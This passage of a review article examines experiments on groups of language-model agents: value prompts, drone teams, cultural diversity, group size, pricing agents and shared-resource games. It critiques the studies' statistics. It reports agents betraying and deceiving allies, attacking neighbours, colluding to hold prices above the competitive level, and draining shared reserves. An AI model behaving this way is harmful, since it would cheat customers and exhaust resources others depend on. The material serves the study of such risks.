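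Because of the formula, a large community also depends on residents putting their own resources into mergers. The three workplaces have a combined maximum of 25. If they split it equally and had equal numbers of workers, they could feed only about six residents indefinitely, while a single merged workplace could feed about 25.

Residents can also get resources by attacking one another. An attacker with the same resources as its victim has a 50% chance of success, and one with 2 more units has an 88% chance. If the attack succeeds, the attacker takes everything the victim had, and the victim is removed. If it fails, nothing happens to either of them. There are no police or courts, so residents have little protection except one another's restraint and fear of revenge.

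### The same value for everyone

In the first set of runs, all 25 residents received the same prompt, which either promoted or rejected one of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers ran each setting three times and measured the average population over each run.

Communities without benevolence or security quickly collapsed. Promoting power or stimulation kept the population low. When communities rejected tradition, the population boomed briefly and then levelled off. Conformity made almost no difference either way. A model from another developer, Mistral, produced similar patterns. Benevolence had the same effect in communities of 100.

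The residents of each community all held the same values, so the differences between these communities come from what residents valued on average and don't show what happens when residents disagree.

The prompts are also stronger than phrases like "without benevolence" suggest. The prompt that removes benevolence tells residents to act with indifference and focus on their own advantage. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, it cut GPT-4o's benevolence score from 5.5 to 1.2, while the prompt promoting benevolence raised it only to 5.9. A comparison of the two prompts therefore mostly measures the effect of removing benevolence.

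The prompts changed more than one value at a time, so an effect attributed to tradition may be partly due to another value that changed with it. Zhang and colleagues checked whether related values moved in the direction that Schwartz's circle predicts, and they did in about half of the checks. They call this consistency high, but chance alone would produce roughly the same result.

Communities with larger populations didn't do better on every measure. As more residents valued tradition, equality of resources rose from 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality, and residents cooperated more, but the community grew less. Output per resident fell from 1.3 to 1.2 units as more residents valued benevolence, and rose as more valued power. But under the output formula, each worker produces more when fewer workers share the same workplaces, so productivity can be high simply because many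 residents have died.

The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to count instances of each kind of behaviour in the logs. Prompts promoting power correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 each) and also with more cooperation (0.67), perhaps because residents seeking control need allies. In one run without benevolence, a resident gave a neighbour a gift to strengthen their alliance and later attacked the neighbour.

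### Mixed communities and tipping points

Zhang and colleagues then varied how many residents received a value prompt. They started with 15 residents and gave each a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of receiving one. Residents without a value prompt kept GPT-4o's usual leanings. Each level again had three runs.

The main results describe abrupt changes in population at a prevalence of about 25% when the prompt removed benevolence, and about 75% when it promoted power. But the paper's appendix puts the abrupt changes for benevolence and tradition near 50%, and describes communities where the prompt promoted power as already close to extinction at that prevalence.

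The experiment can't locate these tipping points precisely. The levels are 25 percentage points apart, so a change reported at 25% may happen at 15% or 35%. The number of residents who receive the prompt also varies by chance, and three runs are too few to average this out. If each of 15 residents independently has a 25% chance of receiving the prompt, more than a third of runs will have fewer than three such residents or more than five.

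These runs also do not show that diversity caused the changes. For benevolence and tradition, the population mostly moved in one direction as prevalence rose, so the changing average is enough to explain the movement. Removing power produced a more irregular pattern, with large fluctuations around 75%, but this may be noise because there were so few runs.

The jumps still matter to anyone who runs a group of agents. When the group is close to a threshold, an operator who adds indifferent agents one at a time and sees no harm from the first few has weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

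### How far a community is from collapse

To estimate how much loss a community could survive, Zhang and colleagues started runs with between 3 and 33 residents. Each day gives one observation: the population that day, and how much it had changed by the next. Averaging the changes at each population size shows where numbers tend to rise and where they tend to fall. An invented example shows how this works:

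| Population today | Average change by tomorrow |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 15 | +0.4 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.3 |

The average change is zero at both 25 and 6, but only 25 is a stable equilibrium, because a community of that size grows back if it loses a few residents and shrinks back if it gains a few. If a community of 6 loses one resident, it tends to go on shrinking, so 6 is an unstable equilibrium and marks the tipping point. A community of 25 would therefore probably recover after losing 18 residents but die out after losing 20.

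The distance between the two levels, here 19, measures the community's safety margin. If conditions get worse, the levels move closer together. Once they meet, both disappear, and the population shrinks whatever its size. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation.

In the real runs, about half the residents received the value prompt:

| Value removed from about half the residents | Distance between the two levels |
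|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 |
| Power | 11.2 |
| Tradition | 21.4 |

If the community with less benevolence lost six residents from its stable level, it would start to decline, while the other three communities would be expected to recover from the same loss.

These communities were mixed, while the baseline was uniform, so the prompts changed both the average and the spread. Removing benevolence from half the residents lowered the average score from about 5.5 to 3.3. A uniform community at 3.3 would have shown how much of the damage came from the average, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run one.

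Removing the value of power opened a gap of about 2.1 points between the two halves of the community and made the community much easier to destroy. Removing tradition opened a slightly larger gap of 2.6 points but made the community a little safer. A wider spread of values can't by itself explain both results, so it evidently matters which value the residents disagree about.

Removing power did harm, which is surprising because promoting it did too. A possible explanation, based on the logs, is that residents in the removal condition were prompted to value equality and avoid hierarchy, and they enforced this so strongly that nobody had much reason to expand. The population then hardly grew.

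Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates by measuring how slowly populations recovered, using the correlation between a population's departure from its average on one day and its departure on the next. The correlation was 0.985 at baseline, 0.993 with less benevolence, 0.989 with less power and 0.958 with less tradition, the same ranking as before. This ranking is more believable than the numbers themselves. Taken literally, the baseline correlation means that a disturbance takes 46 days to shrink by half, but the runs lasted only 50 or 100 days. A population still growing towards its stable level would also produce a high correlation.

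Zhang and colleagues designed CIVA as a stress test and warn that its thresholds depend on the model. The absence of rules probably affects the thresholds at least as much. The Nepalese forest users differed in many ways, but they had ways to deal with people who took too much. If attackers in CIVA lost half their resources when an attack failed, a community might tolerate many more indifferent residents, because even a selfish resident would have a reason not to attack its neighbours.

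### Disagreement when conditions change

CIVA's workplaces follow the same formula throughout, but when a group's surroundings keep changing, a plan that everyone agreed on yesterday may be wrong today. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) tested language-model agents that controlled emergency drones on a ten-by-ten grid. Disasters appeared in different places and changed in severity, and some of the reports the drones received were wrong.

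Each drone had a role with its own priority, such as treating casualties, limiting transport costs or protecting important buildings. The drones discussed the situation in every round. In some runs they then voted on a single location for the whole team, and in others each drone decided for itself. They contained 68% of disasters in time when they voted and 95% when they decided individually.

Most of that difference probably comes from the voting rule. A team that sends every drone to one fire can't put out two, whatever its members want. The comparison that bears on diversity is between drones that all decided individually. Wu and Ito ran their main design alongside a version in which every drone had the same role:

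| How often conditions changed | Main design | Identical roles |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Moderately often | 96.9% | 86.5% |
| Very often | 95.8% | 86.8% |

The identical drones did slightly better than drones with different priorities when conditions changed little, but 9 or 10 points worse when conditions changed more often. They tended to choose the same location and miss the others. The same crowding occurs in the minority game, and the remedy is similar, since drones with different priorities are less likely to make the same choice.

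Each setting had only five runs, so the small difference in the first row means little. The roles also combine values with a division of labour. A medical drone and a logistics drone share the goal of ending the disaster, and giving them different jobs might have worked just as well even if their values had been identical.

Wu and Ito conclude that a moderate amount of disagreement is best. Coverage was highest when the drones' choices were moderately far apart, and lower when they were all the same or very scattered. That finding is about how much the drones' actions differed. When the researchers instead varied the drones' roles, coverage was 91.8% with identical prompts, 96.8% with two or three distinct roles, and 96.9% with conflicting roles. Conflicting priorities did not reduce coverage here, as long as the drones could talk first and no drone needed the others' permission to act.

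### How interaction narrows a group's values

A group can benefit from disagreement only while its members keep disagreeing. The multicultural groups that Xu and colleagues built had difficulty doing so, and their diversity scores were already below the human score of 44.

Choosing different countries didn't increase diversity much. The researchers tried all 11,628 ways of picking five cultures out of 19 with each of three recent models. The most diverse selection scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the model, and most selections scored between 20 and 30. The shortfall compared with real people also grew as the researchers added agents. Newer models weren't necessarily more diverse. A group running on GPT-5.4 scored 25, while one running on the older and smaller GPT-5 mini scored 31.

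Xu and colleagues then let the agents influence one another by showing each agent the other four's answers to a question before it answered again. Groups from six families of models all became less diverse, by an average of 1.27 points after one round. Over five rounds, diversity stayed at the lower level in some groups and kept falling in others, and no group returned to its starting level. Social identity theory, an idea from psychology, suggests that people can react in the opposite way, holding more firmly to their own group's views after meeting outsiders.

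A loss of 1.27 points on a scale of 100 is small, well below the 7 to 15 points that random variation contributes to the scores. It is more convincing that all six groups lost diversity, which would happen only once in 64 attempts if each group were equally likely to gain or lose it. Part of the loss may still be harmless, because seeing other answers could make an agent's own answers less erratic without changing its values.

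The agents also moved slightly closer to the typical answers of the cultures they were playing. An operator who checked each agent separately might therefore conclude that conversation had improved them, even though the group was losing the variety it was built to represent.

To see whether diversity affects decisions, Xu and colleagues had the most and least diverse groups vote on how to spend a public budget. Each group had five agents, and each agent chose 4 of 13 projects, repeating the choice 20 times. The least diverse group concentrated its 400 votes on a few projects, while the most diverse group supported a much broader range. However, the groups represented different countries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of the countries' particular values. Spreading votes more widely also isn't necessarily better, since a group might reasonably give most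 of the money to one project that would prevent a flood.

### What changes as a group grows

The experiments described so far mostly used between 4 and 30 agents, while companies may deploy thousands. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how much group size matters and showed why results from a small group may not hold in a large one. The study doesn't test diversity, because all the agents in each population ran on the same model.

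Two agents at a time met at random, and each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and knew nothing about the wider population. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories, which let them simulate very large populations without running the model every time.

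One pair of words was "White" and "African". A single GPT-4o agent with no memory had no clear preference between them, but populations of such agents did:

| Population | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

One or two chance matches can decide the outcome in a group of three. In a group of 1,000, early coincidences roughly cancel out, so a slight but consistent tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome instead. Someone who tested ten agents might conclude that the result was partly random, even though a larger deployment would produce the same result every time.

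A model's first choice didn't always predict where the group would end up. On its own, Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". This can happen because an agent makes its first choice only once, while its response to a mixed record of matches and mismatches affects every later meeting. Testing a single agent before deployment measures its first choice but can miss how it responds to such a record.

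The number of agents needed to make the outcome certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words the agents chose between. Large populations of identical Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" never agreed, because any population close to agreement on either word drifted away from it.

Populations of different models could also reach opposite outcomes. When the options were "her" and "his", populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same preferences. If a population combined such models, the result might depend on which model was more common, or the agents might never agree. Flint and colleagues leave mixed populations for later work. Without such tests, it would be unwise to assume that a mixed population behaves like an average of the single-model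 populations.

### Sellers that differ in patience or model

In all these experiments, the agents had some reason to want the group to succeed. A regulator of pricing agents might instead hope that differences in the agents' values would break up their cooperation and keep prices low.

The patience experiments by Keppo and colleagues don't show whether diversity itself lowers prices, because each impatient seller also lowered the pair's average patience. The agents' reasoning suggests why patience matters. One patient agent explained that it set its price at $1.79 to avoid a price war, while agents told to care only about immediate profit settled at the competitive price of $1.47. A regulator who wanted low prices would therefore do better with two impatient sellers than with a mixed pair, even though the mixed pair is more diverse.

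Differences between models have a less predictable effect. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested whether copies of the same model collude more easily, since each might be able to guess how the others will respond. The experiments used models from several companies in markets with more than two firms. Overall, markets that mixed models didn't differ significantly in collusion from markets where every firm used the same one. Similarly, Keppo and colleagues found that replacing one agent's model with a much smaller one barely changed the markup.

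The choice of models can matter even without an overall difference. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also found that a single participant could determine how high prices were or how stable they remained. Adding one model that holds prices up may make a market more expensive, while adding one that cuts prices may make it cheaper. If both kinds of mixture are common, these effects can cancel out in the overall comparison. A regulator who knew only how many different models were in use would therefore know very little about what prices to expect.

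In mixed markets, GPT agents did the most to push prices up, and the other models profited by following. DeepSeek's model earned the most from high prices, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, the reverse of their order by tendency to raise prices. If firms could switch models freely, those using GPT would have a reason to do so, and the high prices might then disappear. Another model might instead take over as leader, but the study didn't test this because its markets had fixed members.

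Since a mixture of models doesn't reliably protect customers, a regulator may have to change what sellers gain by colluding. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that damages grow with the size and duration of the overcharge, while a fixed fine stays the same. For example, a $1,000 fine won't deter two sellers that expect to make an extra $50,000, but having to repay everything they overcharged would remove the gain. This would work whether or not the sellers were alike, as long as they cared about the penalty and the regulator could detect the overcharge.

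## Language-model agents that share a limited resource

Agents that overuse a shared resource harm themselves as well as others, because they will need it again later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulator for testing whether language models avoid such overuse. Later experiments have added mixed-model groups and populations of several hundred agents.

### Groups running on a single model

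In GovSim's main scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so a full lake refills after the agents take 50 tons in total, or 10 each. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery closes permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

Piatti and colleagues reported that only the largest models, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, sustained the fish stock. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model and reached the same conclusion. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 sustained the stock for all 12 months, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and every Llama, Mistral and Qwen model tested failed within about two months. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini took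 20 tons each in the first month, before they could talk, and left no fish.

Some groups lasted but fished too little. The GPT-4o agents caught 71 tons each over the year, although each could have caught 120 without harming the lake.

Curvo and colleagues then added a warning to the prompt that if everyone took more than the lake could replace, there would be fewer fish the next month. With this warning, GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months and caught the full 120 tons per agent. The researchers had pointed out a consequence without asking the agents to care about anything new, so the earlier failure was at least partly a lack of foresight. GPT-4o-mini also succeeded without the warning when the researchers presented the same mathematical problem as clearing rubbish from a shared house. Whether a model empties one simulated lake is therefore poor evidence of what it values.

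Newer models can overuse a stock too. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model each manage one household's electricity. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so the four were 11 kWh short in total. They could draw the rest from a shared reserve that could hold 60 kWh. Each agent had instructions to maintain its own service for as long as the run lasted. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the run would last 24 rounds.

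The reserve regrows like a fish stock, fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. The researchers varied the speed of regrowth and measured how far the reserve fell short of half full, averaged over each run:

| Most the reserve can regrow per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
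| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents preserved the reserve only while its regrowth could meet all their needs. Under the conditions in the last row, they nearly emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether this was avoidable by calculating the single policy a planner would choose for all four households to give them the best service over time. The planner kept the reserve at least half full in all four conditions. At the slowest regrowth, the households together need about 1.8 kWh a night more than the reserve can replace, so each would have to give up less than half a kWh, or under 5% of its demand.

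The researchers also calculated that households that cared only about their own service would preserve the reserve if they were patient enough. If they value each round's service 95% as much as the previous round's, service ten rounds ahead keeps 60% of its value, and they preserve the reserve. At 90%, it keeps only 35%, and they drain the reserve about as far as the language models did. The models' behaviour therefore looks more like impatience than selfishness. However, poor planning or a poor grasp of regrowth would produce the same behaviour, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Giving the models more room to reason cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but didn't help the other two models.

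Patience helped sellers at their customers' expense in Keppo and colleagues' markets, but here it would protect the shared reserve for everyone who depends on it.

Despite its setting, this experiment bears more on fisheries and forests than on power grids. An empty reserve in the model does not refill on its own, whereas a real solar battery would start charging again the next sunny day. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also caution that their model leaves out charging limits and the physical network.

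All four households had the same goal. They also had equal power, because any shortage reduced everyone's request by the same proportion. Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) is about unequal power, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that power asymmetries affect what groups of language models achieve together. If one household could draw from the reserve first, it would be the last to suffer from a shortage, so it would have less reason to hold back than its neighbours, even if it valued future service as much as they did. Someone who saw only its withdrawals might wrongly conclude that it was greedier.

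### One partner that behaves differently

Curvo and colleagues also put different models on the same lake. DeepSeek-V3 fished sustainably by itself and GPT-4o-mini did not, so the researchers varied how many of the five agents ran on each:

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average survival in months | Average catch per agent in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 119 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 | 96 |
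| 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 43 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 24 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 24 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 20 |

In the groups with one or two GPT-4o-mini agents, those agents overfished in the first month, then cut their catches after the others proposed a limit. Curvo and colleagues take this as evidence that a strong model can improve a weaker one's behaviour. With more GPT-4o-mini agents, too few fish survived the first harvest for the conversation to help. The figure of 6.3 months is an average of two runs that failed after 3 and 4 months and one that lasted the full 12.

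A damaged lake also needs a stricter limit than a healthy one. Suppose four agents each take 10 tons in the first month and the fifth takes 20. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. If all five then take 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 60 tons at the start of the third month and 20 at the start of the fourth, when the agents take what is left. They could have restored the lake by taking 6 tons each in the second month.

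This may explain a surprising result in the same study. Five copies of GPT-4-turbo caught exactly the sustainable amount all year, but four copies with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average. An agent that kept taking 10 tons would behave perfectly in a uniform group but fail in this one. Curvo and colleagues don't say whether this happened.

Results get worse fairly steadily down the table, and the uniform group at the bottom does about as badly as the mixed groups just above it. The change in the group's average behaviour is enough to explain this.

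*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one agent's small shortfall can ruin the outcome for everyone. Six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, an agent pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, all agents keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. A fair share is 20 units, or 2 a round.

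Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost exactly 2 units every round, and groups of six copies always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent that does this raise 118 units, 2 short of the target, and these mixed groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and one Qwen agent still reached the target, because Claude agents usually contributed an average of 20.9 units each over the game, which brings the total to about 122. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share, and adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents was enough to reach the target in most games.

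A group therefore needs some slack to tolerate varied partners, and this slightly reduces what its members get each time. Gemini's exact habit is the most efficient if everyone shares it, but also the most easily disrupted by a single partner that doesn't.

These habits are not good evidence of the models' values. Four of the five models also paid when the probability of disaster was zero and paying protected nobody. When the researchers told Claude that only its own cash mattered, it almost stopped paying at zero risk, but it still paid about 20 units at a 10% risk. At that risk, six agents that pay nothing can expect to keep 36 units each, while six that pay their fair share keep 20. The groups looked cooperative and reliably reached their target, but they gave up nearly half of what they could have expected to keep.

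### Hundreds of agents with written strategies

Asking a model what to do in every round is expensive, which is one reason these groups are so small. Willis and colleagues instead asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The program's rules stay fixed, but it can react to how many of the others held back in earlier rounds. An operator can read the program before using it.

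The prompts asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy. Willis and colleagues collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. They used four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective, to avoid relying on one. In the common-pool game, however, the word "collective" itself led all three models to write programs more like the selfish ones than like those from the other three collective words.

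The same instruction also had different effects on different models. In a public goods game, the researchers ran each program against every possible sequence of the other players' choices. Collective programs from Claude and GPT cooperated 68% and 67% of the time, while those from Gemini cooperated 39% of the time. Assistants running on different models could therefore differ considerably in how often they cooperate, even if every user gave them the same instruction.

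In the common-pool game, the agents' restraint determines how much of the stock survives each round. Call the stock at the start of a round S, the number of agents n, and the share of agents that hold back c. An agent that holds back takes S/(2n), and one that doesn't takes twice as much. Together they leave R = cS/2. Regrowth then raises the stock to

R + 2R(1 − R/k)

where k is the most the environment can hold, and any excess is lost. Let k be 100 and start with a full stock:

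| Share of agents holding back | Left after the harvest | Stock next round | Where the stock ends up if the share stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 45 | 94.5 | 86 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 84.4 | 44 |
| 50% | 25 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If fewer than two-thirds of the agents hold back, the stock eventually disappears, however full it was at the start. When little is left, R/k is close to zero and each remaining unit grows into almost three, so the stock multiplies by about 1.5c each round. This factor is above 1 only if c, the share of agents that hold back, is more than two-thirds. If 60% hold back, the stock can look healthy for several rounds even though it will eventually run out.

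The two-thirds figure applies only to this game. Few fish stocks can nearly triple between harvests, and a slower-growing stock would require more restraint.

For each mixture of collective and selfish programs, Willis and colleagues drew 200 random groups and had them play 20 rounds. They scored each group's total payoff from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best. Groups made up only of Claude's or GPT's collective programs did well in the common-pool game at every size from 4 to 256. Gemini's programs did well in groups of 4 whatever the mixture, but groups of 64 scored only about 50% even when every program was collective, a problem that testing with four agents would not have revealed.

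In the public goods game, which has no stock, each agent keeps 1 point or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. A contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64. For Claude and GPT, welfare dropped sharply when only about 40% of the group was collective.

Conditional programs could produce such a drop. The typical collective program from Claude or GPT contributed roughly when at least a third of the other agents had done so in the previous round. While enough agents contribute, these programs continue to contribute. If the share falls too low, the condition fails and they all stop. Willis and colleagues regard their evidence for this explanation as weak. Groups of Gemini programs still scored well even when every program was selfish, largely because many of Gemini's selfish programs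 start by contributing.

Changing the share of selfish programs changes the average level of concern for others as well as its spread. Willis and colleagues didn't test a uniform group in which every program gives equal weight to itself and the others, so their results don't show that diversity caused the drop near 40%.

### When only some agents should act

In the third game that Willis and colleagues used, a mixture of attitudes gave the best results. Each agent keeps 1 point or contributes it to prevent a disaster. If at least half the group contributes, everyone gets 2 points, and further contributions add nothing. Groups did best when about half their programs were collective, although groups of Claude's programs needed only about 40%. Groups with many more collective programs contributed more than necessary.

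The benefit of a mixture here isn't only a matter of the average, as a group of 64 shows:

| How the group behaves | Total points |
|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 128 |
| Half always contribute and half never do | 160 |
| Everyone contributes with a 50% chance | About 102 on average |
| Nobody contributes | 64 |

The second and third rows have the same average contribution and differ only in how agents vary around it. The mixed group always reaches the target exactly, while the uniform group misses it almost half the time. These anonymous agents have no way to agree on who should contribute, but in the mixed group their different dispositions determine it. The advantage shrinks if agents in the uniform group contribute more often, since a 60% chance of contributing brings that group's average to about 149.

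The mixed outcome is also an equilibrium, because a contributor that stopped would get 1 point instead of 2. But free-riders get 3 points each while contributors get only 2, and if one contributor fails by mistake, the group's total falls from 160 to 33 in that round.

Crowding problems, such as the minority game, also reward a group for dividing into agents that act and agents that wait. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested this with language models in 43 runs. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent gained a point if it requested when there was room or waited when there wasn't, and otherwise lost one.

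When four agents share a resource that has room for two, agents that decide by coin toss whether to use it would overload it in 31% of rounds. Small language models overloaded it in 54% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can do worse, but they acknowledge that the runs with large and small models may have differed in other ways.

The 72.5% figure also contradicts another of the paper's results, if both describe the same runs. With four agents and room for two, an overload takes at least three requests, so the average agent must have joined an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a category that averaged 21%.

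The clearest comparison is between groups of three agents that all had the same personality prompt and shared a resource with capacity for one. Cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about as often as agents that each requested at random a third of the time. The rate was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents that expected recent trends to continue, and 89% for optimists. Most of these prompts change what an agent expects the others to do rather than its goals, so the differences are better evidence about the effects of beliefs than of values.

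A group can have few overloads and still serve some of its agents poorly. The agents that requested least had long spells without the resource, the longest averaging 73.5 rounds. If two agents always requested and two never did, demand would always equal a capacity of two, but half the group would get nothing.

Mori and Johnson describe their results as "tribalism", but the "tribes" are categories of behaviour. After the runs, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort 154 agents from separate runs by how they had behaved. One cluster requested the resource in 85% of rounds on average, another in 59% and the third in 20%. The agents didn't form alliances, and couldn't have, since they had no way to communicate and didn't know who the others were. The experiment is therefore not evidence that language models divide into camps.

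### Why selfish settings spread

All these groups had fixed members. In practice, users can change an assistant's model or instructions, and they may copy someone whose assistant does better. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users whose assistants played in random groups of either 4 or 64. After every four games, each user compared payoffs with one other random user. If the other's payoff was higher by a tenth of the possible range, the chance of copying that user's model and attitude was 52.5%, and if it was lower by the same amount, the chance was 47.5%. Users occasionally changed a setting at random as well. After 2,000 generations, the populations had settled around these levels:

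| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Such a small bias in copying is enough because it works in the same direction in every generation. In the common-pool game, an agent that takes all it can gets twice as much in that round as a neighbour that holds back. Any decline in their shared stock hurts both of them, so a user who compares the two will see only the selfish agent's advantage.

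In a larger group, less of the damage falls on the agent that causes it. Suppose one agent takes the maximum for 20 rounds while all the others hold back. In a group of 4, the stock shrinks so much that the agent earns only about 15% more than if it had held back too, and the other three lose 42%. In a group of 64, it earns about 97% more and the others lose less than 2%, but nearly all of them have the same incentive to take the maximum.

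Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are collective, on average one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely collective and do very well, which gives other users a reason to copy its members. Random groups of 64 are almost always close to evenly split, so all users face similar conditions and their payoffs differ mainly by how much each one took.

The 91% in the common-pool game is due in large part to one model, Gemini. By the end, 84% of users in that population had chosen it, about half of them with selfish instructions. Gemini's selfish programs happen to preserve the stock in groups of 4, so a regulator who counted selfish instructions would have expected a much worse outcome.

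Huynh and colleagues studied a similar process with their five models, but kept every group at six agents and varied the size of the population. They used the payoffs they had recorded to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. When the population was a single group, copying favoured Qwen, which tended to pay the least. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected in this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model was picked at random. When the population had 30 agents that mixed in random groups, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risks.

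The difference comes from whom each agent is compared with. If a group with one Qwen agent narrowly misses the target at a 90% risk, the Qwen agent can expect to keep 2.2 units and its Gemini partners 2, so Qwen is ahead within that group. But in a larger population, Qwen is also compared with Gemini agents in successful groups, who keep 20 units each. A larger population can therefore favour cooperation if it consists of many small groups, while larger groups tend to undermine cooperation. The result in favour of Gemini isn't very robust, since it disappears when agents give little weight to differences in payoff. At low risk, Qwen won in populations of both sizes.

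The simulations model users as well as agents. Willis and colleagues assume that people can see one another's payoffs, and they leave out brand loyalty and switching costs. Their games most closely resemble shared digital services, where assistants can't identify one another and act too quickly for users to approve each choice. Willis and colleagues note that programs gathering text to train language models have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. The results apply much less directly to fisheries or the climate, where the parties know one another and can negotiate.

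### Adding steady cooperators

If copying pushes a population towards selfishness, an operator might add agents that always cooperate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Ten agents started with 10 tokens each and played ten rounds, deciding in each what share of their wealth to give to a common pool. The game tripled the pool and divided it equally, so an agent got back 0.3 tokens for each one it gave. In some groups, one or two of the ten agents were simple programs that always gave everything.

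Without these programs, the language models at first gave about 55% of their wealth, and the share then fell, much as it does among people. In the researchers' statistical model, which uses DeepSeek-V3 as its baseline, giving fell by 3.1 percentage points a round. Adding one steady cooperator slowed the decline to 0.2 points a round, and with two, giving rose by 1.2 points a round. These figures leave out the steady cooperators' own gifts.

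The effect is weaker than it would be among agents that matched the others' average. Nine such agents that started at 55% would reach about 84% by the tenth round with one steady cooperator in their group. Hu and colleagues also asked each agent what it expected the others to give. With two steady cooperators in the group, the amount agents gave fell about 4 points further below what they expected from others. The agents gave more because others did, but they also took slightly more advantage of others' giving.

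Showing agents what each member had given, instead of only the average, slowed the decline by 3.1 points a round, about as much as adding one steady cooperator. An operator may therefore get a similar benefit by sharing this information, without changing any agent's goals.

The steady cooperators' influence mostly didn't last. In an eleventh round, each agent played once with nine strangers, none of them steady cooperators, and kept only a summary of what it had come to believe. Agents from groups with steady cooperators gave no more than the rest, except that GPT-4.1 agents gave more if they had been in a group with two steady cooperators and public contributions. Otherwise, the best predictor of how much an agent gave was the model it ran on.

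Hu and colleagues didn't compare these groups with ten equally generous agents, so the benefit may come entirely from higher average generosity. A steady cooperator also earns less than any group member that keeps something back, because all ten receive the same share of the pool. If users could choose freely, as in Willis and colleagues' simulation, they would tend to abandon the steady cooperator's settings for more profitable ones, so an operator who relied on steady cooperators would have to keep paying for them.

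## Mixed-model societies and deployed agents

An operator who adds steady cooperators to a group controls all its members, but nobody has that control when agents from different developers share a town, a server or a website. These agents may also interact for weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied interactions of that length in five simulated towns. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

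### How the towns worked

Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days. The agents could move between more than 40 places, such as a library, a police station and a town hall, and had over 120 tools for talking, writing, paying and voting. They kept their memories throughout.

Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits. Every agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Agents could also ask their neighbours for credits or steal them.

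Any agent could propose a law at the town hall. A proposal passed if at least 70% of the agents supported it, counting the proposer. In a full town of ten, the proposer needed six other votes, and any four opponents could block the proposal. A successful proposal could change the constitution, create a new agent or delete an existing one.

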